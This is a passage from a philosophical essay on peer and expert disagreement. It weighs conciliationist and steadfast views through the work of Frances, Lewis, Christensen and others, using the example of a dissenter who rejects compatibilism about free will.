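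He then turns to philosophers who hold minority views in their own specialities. He counts a view as a minority view if hundreds of specialists have an opinion on it and those who reject it, or lean that way, outnumber those who accept it by at least about four to one. Nora's conclusion doesn't meet this condition. If both of the groups that rejected compatibilism in the survey agree with her, roughly 59% are against her and 26% are with her, a ratio of a little over two to one. The case against her is therefore weaker than the case against Frances's dissenters, although they, unlike her, are specialists.

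Frances describes three common ways of keeping a minority belief. The first is to ignore that most others reject it, as philosophers do when they say that disagreement is normal in philosophy and think no more about it. Frances objects that a four-to-one majority against a belief is excellent evidence that the available considerations, taken together, count against it.

Frances names the second way after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics by saying that he was surer of ordinary facts than of their premises. People who can find no mistake in a clever "proof" that the positive integers add to −1/12 may still reject it, because they have far better reason to think that the sum isn't −1/12 than to accept every step of the proof. Frances allows that this can be reasonable for beliefs as secure as "twice two is four". Minority beliefs in philosophy are nowhere near as secure, and he thinks this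 should be obvious to those who hold them. Of the three ways, this is the closest to the steadfast view that a strong argument is enough, but Frances doubts that philosophical arguments are ever likely to be strong enough.

The third way is to explain the majority's opinion. Frances considers five explanations:

1. *I have conclusive evidence that most specialists lack or have misjudged.* This happens occasionally, but he knows of no reason to think that it happens often.
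2. *The very best specialists agree with me.* For this to help, something like 70 or 80% of the leading specialists would have to accept a view that only 15 or 20% of specialists accept overall. The two groups rarely differ so much.
3. *Most of those who seem to disagree don't really.* Philosophers do sometimes defend claims that they don't believe. But when a view is this unpopular, many of them sincerely think it is false.
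4. *Bias or a selection effect has distorted the field's judgement.* Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, largely because many of them were already confident believers when they chose the subject. But to explain a minority view's status, such an effect would have to turn specialists four to one against a claim that their own evidence supports.
5. *On this question I am a better judge than nearly all the specialists who disagree.* A specialist can often say this about philosophers in general, but seldom about other specialists. It may be true of someone breaking new ground, though in that case few others will have formed an opinion yet.

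Frances also argues that the more often bias explains the majority's opinion, the less often a minority opinion is likely to be reasonable. Suppose ten ordinary philosophers hold 30 minority views between them, and bias explains why half of those views are unpopular. The profession must then be terrible at weighing evidence, and it is hard to see why ten of its ordinary members should have weighed it well. Nora isn't in the profession, and whatever biased the philosophers may not have affected her. But she would still need some reason to think that she judges the question better than they do.

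Having an explanation can make a dissenter consistent without making her belief reasonable. Frances compares her to Arif, who hears a bump on a stormy night and decides there is an intruder, though he has five pets and a creaky old house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is sensible given what he already believed, but he still has no good reason to think there is an intruder. Similarly, a dissenter who already believes a poor explanation of the majority's error is often rational to take the further step of keeping her view. But Frances thinks a dissenter's explanation is rarely true, and that she is rarely rational to believe it or to hold the view she ends up with.

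This makes an error theory less valuable than people often assume. If most such explanations are false, Nora needs good evidence for hers to keep her confidence, because a guess would only add a second doubtful belief to the first. Critics who demand an error theory from her usually imply that supplying one would be enough.

Frances admits that his estimates are largely impressions. He says that how often the fifth explanation holds is an empirical matter he doesn't know how to settle, and he doesn't argue for his claim that people rarely have good reason to believe the fourth. Even if his estimates are right, they describe dissenters in general, and a particular dissenter may have unusually good evidence of bias. Klier objects in *Reason Trumps All* that an expert's argument matters more than how many other experts reject it. But the dissenter has to judge how good the argument is, and the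 other experts' opinions are evidence about whether she has judged it well.

An earlier paper, Frances's *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, is about people who admit that those who disagree with them are better judges. Frances defines a superior as someone who is more intelligent and better informed, has thought about the question longer and in more depth, is at least as careful and no more biased, and has fairly considered all the dissenter's significant evidence. He imagines a philosopher who learns from a poll that 98 of his 100 superiors reject his view. Frances says the philosopher should give up the view even if his reasoning was perfect, because the poll is very good evidence that he has failed to appreciate something important.

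Frances allows that there may be about four kinds of exception. In one, the dissenter traces the whole disagreement to a single assumption, which the superiors admit they cannot defend. Frances isn't sure that this would excuse the dissenter, and he thinks it rarely happens. To establish that her case is of this kind, Nora would have to know both which step of her argument compatibilists reject and that they have nothing to say in support of rejecting it.

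### Lewis's case for strong modesty

Lewis thinks that people should go further and, in nearly all cases, let the opinions of their peers and superiors determine their credence, giving their own conviction no more weight than one other peer's.

In Lewis's first example, Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who have told each other everything they think bears on whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows their credences and knows that they are peers, but he knows nothing about the tree. He has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is 0.6. If they disagreed like this about thousands of trees, he would do better by splitting the difference each time than by siding with one of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also split the difference, because they know as much as Oliver does about how reliable they are, and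 the right credence can't depend on which of them one is.

Adam might protest that, unlike Oliver, he has seen the leaves. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his reasons, so if he moved to 0.6 and then back up because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice. Kelly makes the reverse complaint about counting a compatibilist's belief as well as her arguments. Both complaints depend on how much the credences leave out. If Beatrice is a tree expert who has left her glasses at home, as one reader of the essay suggested, her 0.4 doesn't show this, and Adam would be right to give it less weight. But if Adam knows only that she is his peer and isn't convinced by the leaves, Lewis's answer looks correct.

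Modesty helps more when many people have an opinion. If people's estimates are centred on the truth and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, to about a third of one person's error for ten people and a tenth for a hundred. Lewis thinks an outsider should often adopt the experts' view without averaging in her own, just as someone who has read an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time from a sundial.

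His example closest to Nora's is about the minimum wage. A student in an introductory economics class learns that if the law sets wages above what some workers' labour is worth to employers, employers may dismiss those workers, so everyone loses. Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment, and leaned towards favouring one overall. They all know the argument that may seem decisive to the student, so they probably also know things the student doesn't. The compatibilists who teach Nora's argument are in a similar position.

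Lewis doesn't think finding fault with the experts is enough to change this. He asks anyone who tries it, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but the critic needs a better one. They may have ideological biases, but amateurs can have the same biases and know less economics. Even a bias that affects only the experts may not outweigh their other advantages. And if the critic is a better judge than the professionals, another group, such as thoughtful people outside universities, may be equally good judges and also disagree with the critic.

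The answer can also support the majority view. According to Lewis, belief in God is a strong predictor of thinking that determinism rules out free will. Someone confident that religious philosophers' belief in God is irrational could therefore give less weight to the specialists on Nora's side. Lewis adds that compatibilism would still be far from unanimous without the religious philosophers, so this would not justify extreme confidence in it.

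A reader of the essay challenged him with an example about vagueness. Supervaluationism is a theory about borderline cases, such as a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Roughly, a statement is true on this theory only if it would be true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Many philosophers who accepted the theory were cleverer than the reader and had studied vagueness more, but he thought it extremely implausible and believed he could explain why. He proposed to conclude from his arguments against it that these philosophers were not his peers on this question.

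Lewis answered that if supervaluationism were the consensus, the reader should accept it even though it seemed false to him. To reject it, he would need to explain why philosophers who specialise in vagueness fail to appreciate the reasons that refute it. They might all be making the same mistake, but he had more likely misjudged the reasons. Lewis compared him to a crank who thinks there are only as many real numbers as whole numbers and decides that the mathematicians who disagree must be fools. The reader replied that if a person's mistake about one obvious truth counts against her on other questions, it should count against her on that question too. Lewis accepted that we can think less of people who deny obvious truths, but only because so many others agree that those truths are obvious. An outsider who disagrees with the specialists usually doesn't have such widespread agreement on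 his side.

Much of this depends on Lewis's claim that modest people are right more often. He grants that they will sometimes be slow to accept a new truth, but says mavericks are wrong more often than right. His only evidence about the contrarians with the best reputations is his own impression that their bold claims do better than chance but are still wrong more often than not. If that is accurate, even they should usually expect the consensus to be right.

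### Lord's attack on Independence

Conciliationists would lose their main argument if Independence were false. *From Independence to Conciliationism* (Lord, 2013) presents counterexamples to it. In one, a tenant has just moved into an apartment where Adams used to live and still gets mail. A sorter at the post office, who knows only about the mail, believes that Adams lives there. The tenant should obviously dismiss this belief. The natural reason is that the landlord told her who lives there and she has seen the rooms, but Independence requires her to set those reasons aside because they led her to her own belief.

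A defender could say that the tenant may dismiss the sorter simply because she has more evidence. Lord finds it bizarre that she would be allowed to say she has more evidence but not what it is. He imagines a referee who stays silent when she makes the general claim but blows a whistle as soon as she gives the details.

Lord then considers two weaker principles. The first restricts the rule to people who have the same evidence. He objects with an example in which a philosophy professor and a student disagree about the conclusion of a passage in an exam. Both have read the passage, but the professor can surely point to the sentence that settles the matter. The second principle restricts the rule to full peers. Lord imagines two equally reliable roommates who have the same evidence that Adams has moved out, but one still thinks she lives there. He thinks the other roommate can dismiss this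 belief because of the evidence they share, without first finding out whether his friend is drunk. He expects conciliationists to disagree about the roommate case.

Justin defends a narrower version of Independence, under which people must set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. In his example, Rory and Max are equally reliable about common historical knowledge, and Max denies that the Black Death happened. Rory can't reply that everyone learns about it at school. But she may use what she learned from a magazine article she read recently, because it goes beyond the knowledge on which she and Max are equals. The tenant could cite the landlord in the same way. Justin admits that the details need more work, since it is unclear what Rory should do if Max has read the article too.

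None of this helps Nora much. In Lord's first two cases, the person who stands firm has more evidence or is a better judge, and in the third the two are equals. Lord himself says it would clearly be irrational to dismiss people one regards as superiors simply because one has already reached a different view. Justin's version would let Nora use evidence that the philosophers lack, but she has none, because they know her argument. Lord also thinks his counterexamples show that defenders of conciliationism can't derive it from a principle like Independence, but he says they don't show that it is false.

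### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Many epistemologists reject conciliationism. If people should lose confidence in a view when competent people disagree with it, conciliationists should lose confidence in conciliationism. Lewis takes this objection more seriously than most, since he thinks only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his. He suggests making an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, though he calls this solution inelegant. He also points out that the objection, if it succeeds, shows only that people shouldn't believe the theory, not that it is false.

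Adam Elga proposed a similar exception. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, objects that it goes against the reasons for being modest. Philosophers reach their theories of rationality by the same kind of thinking they use on Newcomb's problem, so if expert disagreement should make them doubt their conclusions about Newcomb's problem, it should make them doubt their theories of rationality too.

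Justin looks for an answer that needs no exception. The objection is most damaging to the rule that people should suspend judgement whenever peers disagree. If people should instead move towards a weighted average of their peers' credences, a theory can survive some opposition. For instance, if eight peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two have a credence of 0.1, the average is 0.66, so all ten can think it more likely true than not. Justin claims only that this could happen. If Lewis is right about what epistemologists think, the actual average may well be below 0.5.

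Christensen accepts that conciliationists may have to doubt their own theory, but argues that they can reasonably go on following it. He imagines Modini, a student who starts with a credence of 0.95 that two-boxing is the right choice in Newcomb's problem. She learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists favour two-boxing and over 20% favour one-boxing, and lowers her credence to 0.75. Then some older students, whom she has good reason to consider better philosophers, tell her that a rational person trusts her own judgement and ignores evidence that she might be mistaken. Out of modesty, Modini comes to think that they are probably right about rationality. But she keeps her credence in two-boxing at 0.75, which is irrational by their standard.

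Many philosophers think it can't be rational to hold a belief that one considers irrational. One defence of Modini is that she expects her modest credences to be more accurate than the ones her new theory recommends. Christensen used to give this defence of such cases, but he now thinks it isn't general enough. It depends on how the accuracy of a credence is measured, which philosophers also dispute. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If inaccuracy is the distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it doesn't), a credence of 0.6 in heads has an expected inaccuracy of 0.48, while a credence of 1 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.4. On this measure, someone would expect to be more accurate if she were certain of heads, yet 0.6 is plainly the reasonable credence. If Modini accepted this measure, she would expect to be more accurate at 0.95 than at 0.75.

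His new defence is simpler. A man who learns that thin air has probably made his calculation irrational should trust the answer less, whatever his theory of rationality, because thin air leads people to wrong answers. Modini has learned only that her credence fails to express unshaken trust in her own mind. This isn't evidence that she has misjudged the arguments about Newcomb's problem, so she has no reason to change her credence.

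This seems to show that a conciliationist can doubt her theory and follow it without being unreasonable. But it gives Nora no reason to follow the theory if she doesn't already accept it. Christensen's defence assumes that modest credences are the rational ones and that the older students are wrong, and a steadfast writer would deny both. Most conciliationists who tell Nora to be less sure about free will should admit that they can't be very sure of their advice.

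### The threat of general scepticism

Another worry is that conciliationists would have to give up far too many beliefs. Conciliationists largely accept this consequence in philosophy. Christensen cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers, in which two randomly chosen philosophers were likely to disagree on roughly half of 100 questions. The answers didn't divide philosophers into a few large schools, one of which might have been right about nearly everything. A philosopher who was right about most of these questions would have to be extremely lucky or exceptionally talented, and few have good reason to think that of themselves. Frances says he has almost no controversial philosophical beliefs.

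The consequences would be much worse if the same reasoning applied to everyday beliefs. Christensen imagines a man in an aluminium-foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. The man says that Elvis appeared in his morning waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. He disputes so many of other people's beliefs that, if they set aside everything in dispute, they have almost nothing left to show that they are more reliable than he is.

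Christensen's solution is to distinguish two rules that might be drawn from Independence. The first requires people to move towards a critic's view unless they have independent reason to think they are better placed than the critic. Nobody has such a reason about the man in the foil hat, so this rule leads to scepticism. Christensen prefers the second rule, which requires people to move towards a critic's view to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the critic is at least as well placed as they are. Nobody has much reason to think that about the man in the foil hat, so people can ignore him.

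A slightly awkward consequence of the second rule is that the more someone disputes, the less independent evidence she has that her critics are reliable, and the less she has to concede to them. A person who rejects all of medicine could therefore have to concede less to doctors than someone who questions a single treatment. The effect is limited, because even the person who rejects medicine can see that doctors are intelligent and have spent years studying the body. Christensen makes a similar point about two people who disagree about abortion and many related questions.

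The choice of rule also matters for Nora. Under the first, she would have to lose confidence simply because she can't show that she is better placed than the philosophers, and an error theory would be one of the few things that could help her. Under the second, her lack of an explanation isn't enough by itself to count against her. She has to lose confidence only to the extent that she has independent evidence that philosophers are good judges of this question. So the lack of any way to check philosophers' record on free will helps her under the second rule but not the first.

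## Explanations of expert error drawn from the argument itself

On an intermediate position, people need some explanation of their critics' mistake, but they can take it from the disputed argument itself. Someone working through a problem may discover a mistake that is easy to make, perhaps because she nearly made it herself. If another person gives exactly the answer this mistake leads to, she can explain the error without knowing anything about that person's motives or training.

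Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving proposed this kind of explanation in 2012. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, describes their main example. A student is taking a multiple-choice maths test that she knows sometimes contains decoys, wrong answers that seem right at first. On a question about dice, she is about to choose C when she notices that it counts the 2 twice, so she chooses A. Her friend, who is just as good at these tests, chooses C. It seems the student can stay confident in A and conclude that her friend fell for the decoy.

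### The bat and the ball

A familiar puzzle works the same way. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, because $1.10 splits neatly into a dollar and ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1, so 2*b* + 1 = 1.10, which means the ball costs five cents and the bat costs $1.05.

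Suppose Ruth first thinks of ten cents, adds up the prices, sees that the total is too high and works out the correct answer, five cents. She has also learned that a capable person could easily get it wrong, since she almost did. When her equally capable friend Sam says ten cents, she has a good explanation for his error, which is that he stopped at the answer she nearly gave. If he had said seven cents, she would still think he was wrong, but she couldn't explain his mistake.

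Sam can't explain Ruth's answer the same way. Five cents is hardly anyone's first thought, and she can tell him that she considered ten cents and rejected it. Ruth can also test her explanation by asking Sam to add up the two prices. If he simply went with his first thought, he should then change his answer. If he still says ten cents, she needs a different explanation.

### Musicians and mental arithmetic

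Ruth seems to be breaking Christensen's Independence principle, which forbids her from using the disputed reasoning to judge how far to trust Sam. Christensen (2014) compares two cases in *Disagreement and Public Controversy* to show what the principle allows. In Music Contest, he hears several high-school musicians and becomes convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to him thinks the opposite, but Christensen can more or less ignore his opinion because he turns out to be Aksel's father. In Mental Math, Christensen and a friend disagree about a restaurant bill, and he can't reason that his friend must have made a mistake because the answer is $43.

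The two cases differ because the father's opinion of Aksel gives Christensen no reason to doubt his beliefs about the psychology of parents, while the friend's answer gives him a reason to doubt the calculation he would use to dismiss it. Christensen admits that his beliefs about parents may be less reliable than his arithmetic, so greater reliability doesn't explain the difference.

Cases in which people fall into a known trap can be grouped with Music Contest. In *Belief in the Face of Controversy*, Kornblith observes that many people think the capital of Maine is Portland, when it is Augusta. Their disagreement doesn't trouble him, because he knows that people often assume an unfamiliar state's largest city is its capital. He has also checked a map, and he expects that the others would change their minds if they saw it.

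Ruth's explanation has something in common with both cases. It relies on people's tendency to accept the first answer that comes to mind, which is general psychology, like the bias of parents. But it also assumes that ten cents is the wrong answer, which Sam disputes and Ruth knows only from her own calculation.

### Whether the student relies on her mathematics

Arsenault and Irving think the student in their example does rely on the disputed reasoning, and is right to. She would naturally think "she counted the 2 twice", and it would be odd for her to think only that she herself seems to have avoided a decoy. To make sure, she would go over the mathematics again rather than check whether C had really seemed like a decoy to her.

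Christensen replies that the woman doesn't need to assume that her mathematics is correct. Before seeing the question, she could have predicted that if she ever seemed to spot a decoy and her friend chose that answer, she would probably be the one who was right. This prediction uses facts about her reasoning without assuming that the reasoning is sound. It gives her grounds to trust herself, so she can then say that her friend counted the 2 twice. She also has reason to check the mathematics again, because someone who gets the same result twice is more likely to be right.

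To decide between the two accounts, Christensen changes the test so that it contains as many "double decoys", correct answers that look like decoys, as real decoys. In the past, when the student thought she had avoided a decoy and her friend chose it, the friend was right half the time. The student reasons about the dice as before and has the same explanation of her friend's choice, but now she clearly can't dismiss his answer. If the explanation alone had justified dismissing it in the first test, it should also do so in the second.

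Making the explanation more specific doesn't help either. Christensen imagines two friends doing long calculations in which the usual mistake is forgetting to carry a 1. Their answers differ by 10. Each can point to a place where a forgotten 1 would produce the other's answer, and they have been right equally often in such disagreements. Neither should be confident in their explanation of the other's error, even though it is precise.

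A defender of Arsenault and Irving could say that the student's mathematics was a good reason in the first test and still is in the second, where the double decoys outweigh it. Kelly's Total Evidence View suggests that, in disagreements generally, an argument can be outweighed and still be a good reason. If so, a special rule such as Independence would be unnecessary.

Christensen answers with two more students, who both calculate that 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15. The first knows that the examiners assigned each right answer at random to one of five letters, so before reading the question she gave answer C a 20% chance of being right. C turns out to be 15, and she is right to trust her calculation over the 20% figure. The second learns that she has taken a drug that leaves people feeling clear-headed but getting such sums right only 20% of the time. She should lower her credence in 15 to about 0.2.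 Only the first can rely on her calculation, although the figure is 20% in both cases. Christensen thinks the natural explanation is a rule like Independence, which stops people from fully relying on reasoning they have grounds to distrust.

He seems to be right about what justifies the student's confidence. But Arsenault and Irving are right that some explanations of error are available only to people who have worked through the argument. Ruth, for example, found the trap by doing the puzzle. How much she should trust her explanation depends on how often people are right when they think they have found such a trap.

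### The $450 share

When the friend says that each diner owes $450, the other diner can dismiss this answer, apparently because a share can't be larger than the whole bill. But Christensen points out that this is also the diner's reason for believing that her share isn't $450, so she seems to be relying on the disputed reasoning.

Her great confidence can't be the whole explanation. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers that add up to its entry in the draw. He is 99.9999% sure that his friend's ticket has lost. He adds its numbers in his head and finds that the total doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper. Then she does the same and says that she has won. Unless she is joking, he should become far less sure, despite his initial confidence.

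Christensen explains the $450 case by saying that common-sense checks, such as comparing a share with the total bill, go wrong much less often than mental arithmetic. The friend probably did the arithmetic without checking the result. Elga says that the friend's answer strikes the diner as insane, and that she could have said before dinner that she would probably be right in any disagreement where the other person's answer struck her that way.

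Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, rejects both explanations. The diner's only way of knowing that she made the check is to remember her reasoning, so he doubts that this knowledge is independent of the reasoning. He also thinks she could still dismiss $450 if she learned that her friend had made the same check. Elga allows that the diner should treat the two answers equally if she and her friend each found the other's answer insane and she expected both to be right equally often in such cases. Bogardus finds this deeply implausible. In his view, the diner "just sees" that $450 is wrong, as people just see that 2 + 2 = 4. Her friend either doesn't see it, and so lacks some of the diner's evidence, or sees it and is thinking badly if she still says $450.

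Of the three, Bogardus comes closest to saying that the argument is enough. But many people who wrote to vos Savant would surely have said they could just see that two closed doors meant even chances. His first objection also seems weak, because a person can remember making a check without assuming that it gave the right result. Background knowledge about which checks rarely fail therefore seems to explain the $450 case better. It also explains why the lottery case differs, since both friends in it relied on mental arithmetic.

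### Whether the explanation is circular

If Ruth uses "ten cents is the trap" to decide whether ten cents is wrong, she seems to be arguing in a circle. Arsenault and Irving would say the circle isn't vicious, because she has explained why a capable person would find the wrong answer plausible, not just repeated that it is wrong. Christensen would say it is vicious if she assumes her calculation is correct, but that she doesn't have to assume this.

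Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to Independence, but revises the principle instead of abandoning it. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* slightly adapts one of these counterexamples. In it, Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Boris then meets Quinn, a stranger, who says that Peggy isn't there. It seems legitimate for Boris to combine Cho's two statements and dismiss Quinn, even though Quinn denies one of them.

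Moon's revised principle has exceptions that allow this kind of reasoning under certain conditions. According to Moon, the principle shows two new ways people can stand firm in real disputes, one about whether God exists and one about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

Christensen worries that the exceptions permit too much. One of them lets people use the disputed reasoning to criticise an opponent's belief, provided the criticism doesn't imply that the belief is false. Suppose a forecaster expects rain tomorrow and an equally good colleague with the same data doesn't. He might say that the data make rain highly probable, so she must have misread them. This doesn't imply that her forecast is wrong, since people who misread data can be right by luck. The exception therefore seems to let him dismiss her, which a principle like Independence is meant to prevent.

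In Christensen's own revision, people treat themselves rather like measuring instruments. Alicia reasons correctly from two reliable reports about some people's birthdays and reaches a credence of 0.99 in her conclusion. Then she learns that she has taken a drug. People on the drug who become this confident after such reasoning are wrong 30% of the time. She should set aside how well the reports support her conclusion and ask how likely it is to be true, given that someone in her condition became so confident of it. That probability is about 0.7, and her final credence should reflect it.

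This version handles Boris's case without a special exception. When a reliable source makes a claim and gives a reason to distrust a stranger who denies it, the claim is usually true. Boris can know this without assuming that Peggy is at the party.

Even so, it is hard to say exactly what people must set aside. Brauer (2022), in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean a type of reasoning or one particular episode of it, and argues that the principle is false on the first reading and extremely weak on the second. If it covered only one episode, Ruth could apparently do the sum again and rely on the second attempt. Christensen thinks the principle has to cover more, because a pilot who notices her altitude before doing any calculation already has reason to distrust whatever calculation she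 does next. But he admits that he has no precise formulation.

### Inferring bias from the argument

Some people go further and infer from their own argument that their critics are biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) explains that conciliationists and their opponents both let people discount a biased critic but disagree about when. Christensen requires a reason independent of the disputed reasoning, as with Aksel's father. Michael Bergmann, who rejects conciliationism, holds that people can keep a belief if they can explain a peer's error, for example by bias on the question. Richard Fumerton thinks he can partly discount respected intellectuals who disagree with him because he believes he has more self-knowledge than many other academics.

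Ballantyne rejects an argument that would make it easy to attribute bias to the philosophers. Nora would start from the claim that her view is correct and infer that they are mistaken. Since they are able, well informed and unlikely to have made a simple slip, she would conclude that they must be biased. Anyone could argue this way against any opponent, even a better judge, and never have to change her mind.

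### Traps that specialists already know

A tempting mistake in reasoning can explain a profession's error better than many other explanations can. It isn't plausible that most of a profession is joking or drunk, but thousands of people can make the same mistake if it is tempting enough.

But specialists usually know the common traps in their subject, often because they have watched students fall into them. If a teacher who had set the bat-and-ball puzzle for years said ten cents, Ruth should suspect that she had misread the question. Perhaps the bat costs $1, not $1 more than the ball, and ten cents is right. Christensen notes that people can find a specific explanation of error for an epistemic superior as easily as for a peer, but that dismissing a superior on this basis would be irrational.

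Nora can suggest an explanation for the compatibilists' error. Perhaps they notice that people in a deterministic world can still do what they want, and mistake this for having control over what they do. But they have heard this many times, and most have not changed their minds. They can also explain her error, by saying that she confuses having causes for her actions with being forced to act. Each side can therefore explain the other's mistake, like the two friends who each think the other forgot to carry a 1, but the compatibilists have had much more practice than Nora.

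This kind of explanation is most convincing when the experts have never examined the argument. Suppose an outsider finds that a standard estimate counts the same cost twice, and nobody in the field seems to have discussed it. The specialists may simply have accepted a figure that looked right, as Sam did. Or they may have noticed the apparent double-counting long ago and had a good reason for it that seemed too obvious to write down. The outsider can ask them, and her explanation fails if they study the objection carefully and still defend the estimate.

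## Separating one's own impression from one's considered belief

If someone asks Nora about free will, she could truthfully answer that the argument seems sound to her but probably has a flaw she hasn't found. According to the second intermediate position, the two camps answer different questions. Steadfast writers describe what she should conclude from the arguments she has examined, while conciliationists describe how confident she should be given everything she knows, including what the specialists think.

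### Two credences

Lewis distinguishes a "credence by my lights" from a "credence all things considered". In his oak tree example, Adam's credence is 0.8 by his own lights but 0.6 all things considered, after he gives equal weight to his peer Beatrice's 0.4. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a 2008 blog discussion in which a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they factored in other people's opinions, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

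An impression in this sense differs from a belief about what the arguments support. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives the example of Ash, who works through a logic problem and gets one answer, then sees that Violet, a better logician, got the opposite. A logic problem always supports its correct answer, and Violet is probably right, so Ash should believe that the problem supports Violet's answer. Yet when Ash goes through the steps, she still gets her own answer. The paper calls this an inclination, a judgement a person makes while setting aside some of her evidence. Jurors make a similar judgement when a judge tells them to disregard a video that the police obtained without a warrant.

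It can be hard to set other people's opinions aside completely. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that there are many degrees of indirectness between checking something oneself and taking someone's word for it. Nora learned her argument from books by philosophers, and their confidence may have increased hers. Still, she can set the survey aside and ask how the argument looks to her.

### Why groups need people's own impressions

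Suppose a third peer, Charlie, looks at the tree and arrives at 0.4. The average of the three impressions is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 and reports that figure, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6. Half of Beatrice's figure came from Adam, so Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times and Beatrice half a time. Lewis gives this example to show why people should usually report the credence they formed on their own, even though they should believe the one they reach after taking their peers' views into account.

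The error gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each newcomer starts at 0.4, averages that with all the figures already reported, and reports the result. Each will report 0.6. After a hundred people, everybody seems to think the tree is probably an oak, although only Adam concluded that from looking at it. The average of their impressions is about 0.40. In a 2018 discussion with Lewis, Oliver Habryka compares such cascades to panics and stampedes, in which everyone mainly watches what everyone else does. Nora's survey is likewise more useful to her if the philosophers answered with their own impressions.

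Deferring can also make a group's votes less accurate. Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* describes a five-person logic team that submits whichever of two answers gets the most votes. The best member is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 75% of the time, independently of one another. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time. If two or more of the others copy the best member, that member's answer always wins and the team is right only 90% of the time. An ordinary member who disagrees with the best one has only a 25% chance of being right, but she can still have good reason to vote for her own answer, because the team does better when its members don't all defer.

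### Sumner's worker ants

The economist Scott Sumner has for years defended views that he thinks the evidence as a whole doesn't favour. In a 2016 post on Econlib, he compared himself to a worker ant. His job is to study monetary policy independently of the consensus and report what he finds, while others reach different conclusions. But he wrote that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy that the consensus favours. He compares this to a fund manager who researches shares as though he could beat the market but advises his mother to buy an index fund, which follows the market. Share prices are accurate only because many people do such research, but any one of them is unlikely to beat the market.

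A reader asked Sumner what he would do if he chaired the Federal Reserve and could overrule its committee, a crisis like 2008 was starting, and he was convinced the committee was about to repeat its mistakes. Sumner said he would defer to the committee. He wouldn't want a lone economics blogger to have that power if he didn't know who the blogger was, and learning that it was him shouldn't change his mind.

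Critics called Scott Sumner's position incoherent. Nintil's *Scott Sumner's amusing philosophy* imagines him starting a hedge fund that he expects to beat the market while telling his friends to invest elsewhere. It compares his position to saying "It is raining, but I don't know whether it is raining." A commenter called Philo objected more helpfully that if Sumner would advise his mother to buy the index fund, then he believes the index fund is the better investment. On this view, his faith in his own fund is only an inclination to believe, which other considerations outweigh.

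Sumner rejected this in a later post, *You can’t have it both ways*. He had argued that central banks cancel out the effect of government spending on the economy. He wrote that the best forecast was that he was wrong, but that he would keep arguing for this view because he would otherwise be "of no use to society". He said there was no answer to what he *really* believed, since he believed different things at different levels.

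I think Philo was right, and that Sumner could accept the correction and give up very little. An argument can look sound to someone who thinks its conclusion is probably false, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Sumner invites the charge of contradiction by calling both attitudes beliefs, whereas Lewis avoids it by saying plainly that one's all-things-considered credence is one's actual credence.

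Sumner also has to decide whose opinions make up the consensus. He first wrote that there was no objective reason to think his political views were better than those of "any other person". When his fellow blogger David Henderson asked on Econlib (2016) whether that included Stalin, Sumner said he had meant any other *similar* person. So a dissenter who defers in the end still has to judge for herself whom to defer to.

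### Everett's two principles

Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, defends a view closer to Sumner's. He and his brother have a game in which they work out square roots in their heads, and each wins about half the time. When their answers differ, Everett suspends judgement until they check. He also has an old friend who is about as good a philosopher as he is, but when they disagree about philosophy, he sticks to his view. Both responses seem rational to him, and he explains them with two principles:

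- **Probability:** believe whatever is most likely to be true given all the evidence, including what other people think.
- **Autonomy:** base beliefs only on objective evidence and arguments, using one's own judgement, and ignore the mere probability that other people are right.

Everett says the first principle suits people who have to act. Doctors, for instance, are supposed to follow their profession's agreed standards of care and not their own eccentric theories. The second principle suits people who want to understand a subject or add to it. Hard problems are usually too much for one person, so a field needs many people to develop and test different theories.

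Everett calls beliefs formed under the first principle "perceptions" and those formed under the second "opinions". Nora could perceive that compatibilism is probably true while holding the opinion that it is false. Like Sumner, Everett says there is no answer to which she really believes. He admits that it is odd to give people two sets of beliefs that sometimes conflict, but thinks the distinction is worth making anyway.

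It is not obvious that an opinion has to be a belief, and Everett grants that scientists in industry often work on ideas they consider unlikely. But he thinks most philosophers are bad at pretending and argue best for what they believe, and that hardly anyone could endure decades of ridicule, as Galileo did, without being convinced they were right. He concedes that this is a point about psychology and perhaps not about ideal reasoning. It might explain why Nora would work harder if convinced, but it gives her no reason to think her argument is sound.

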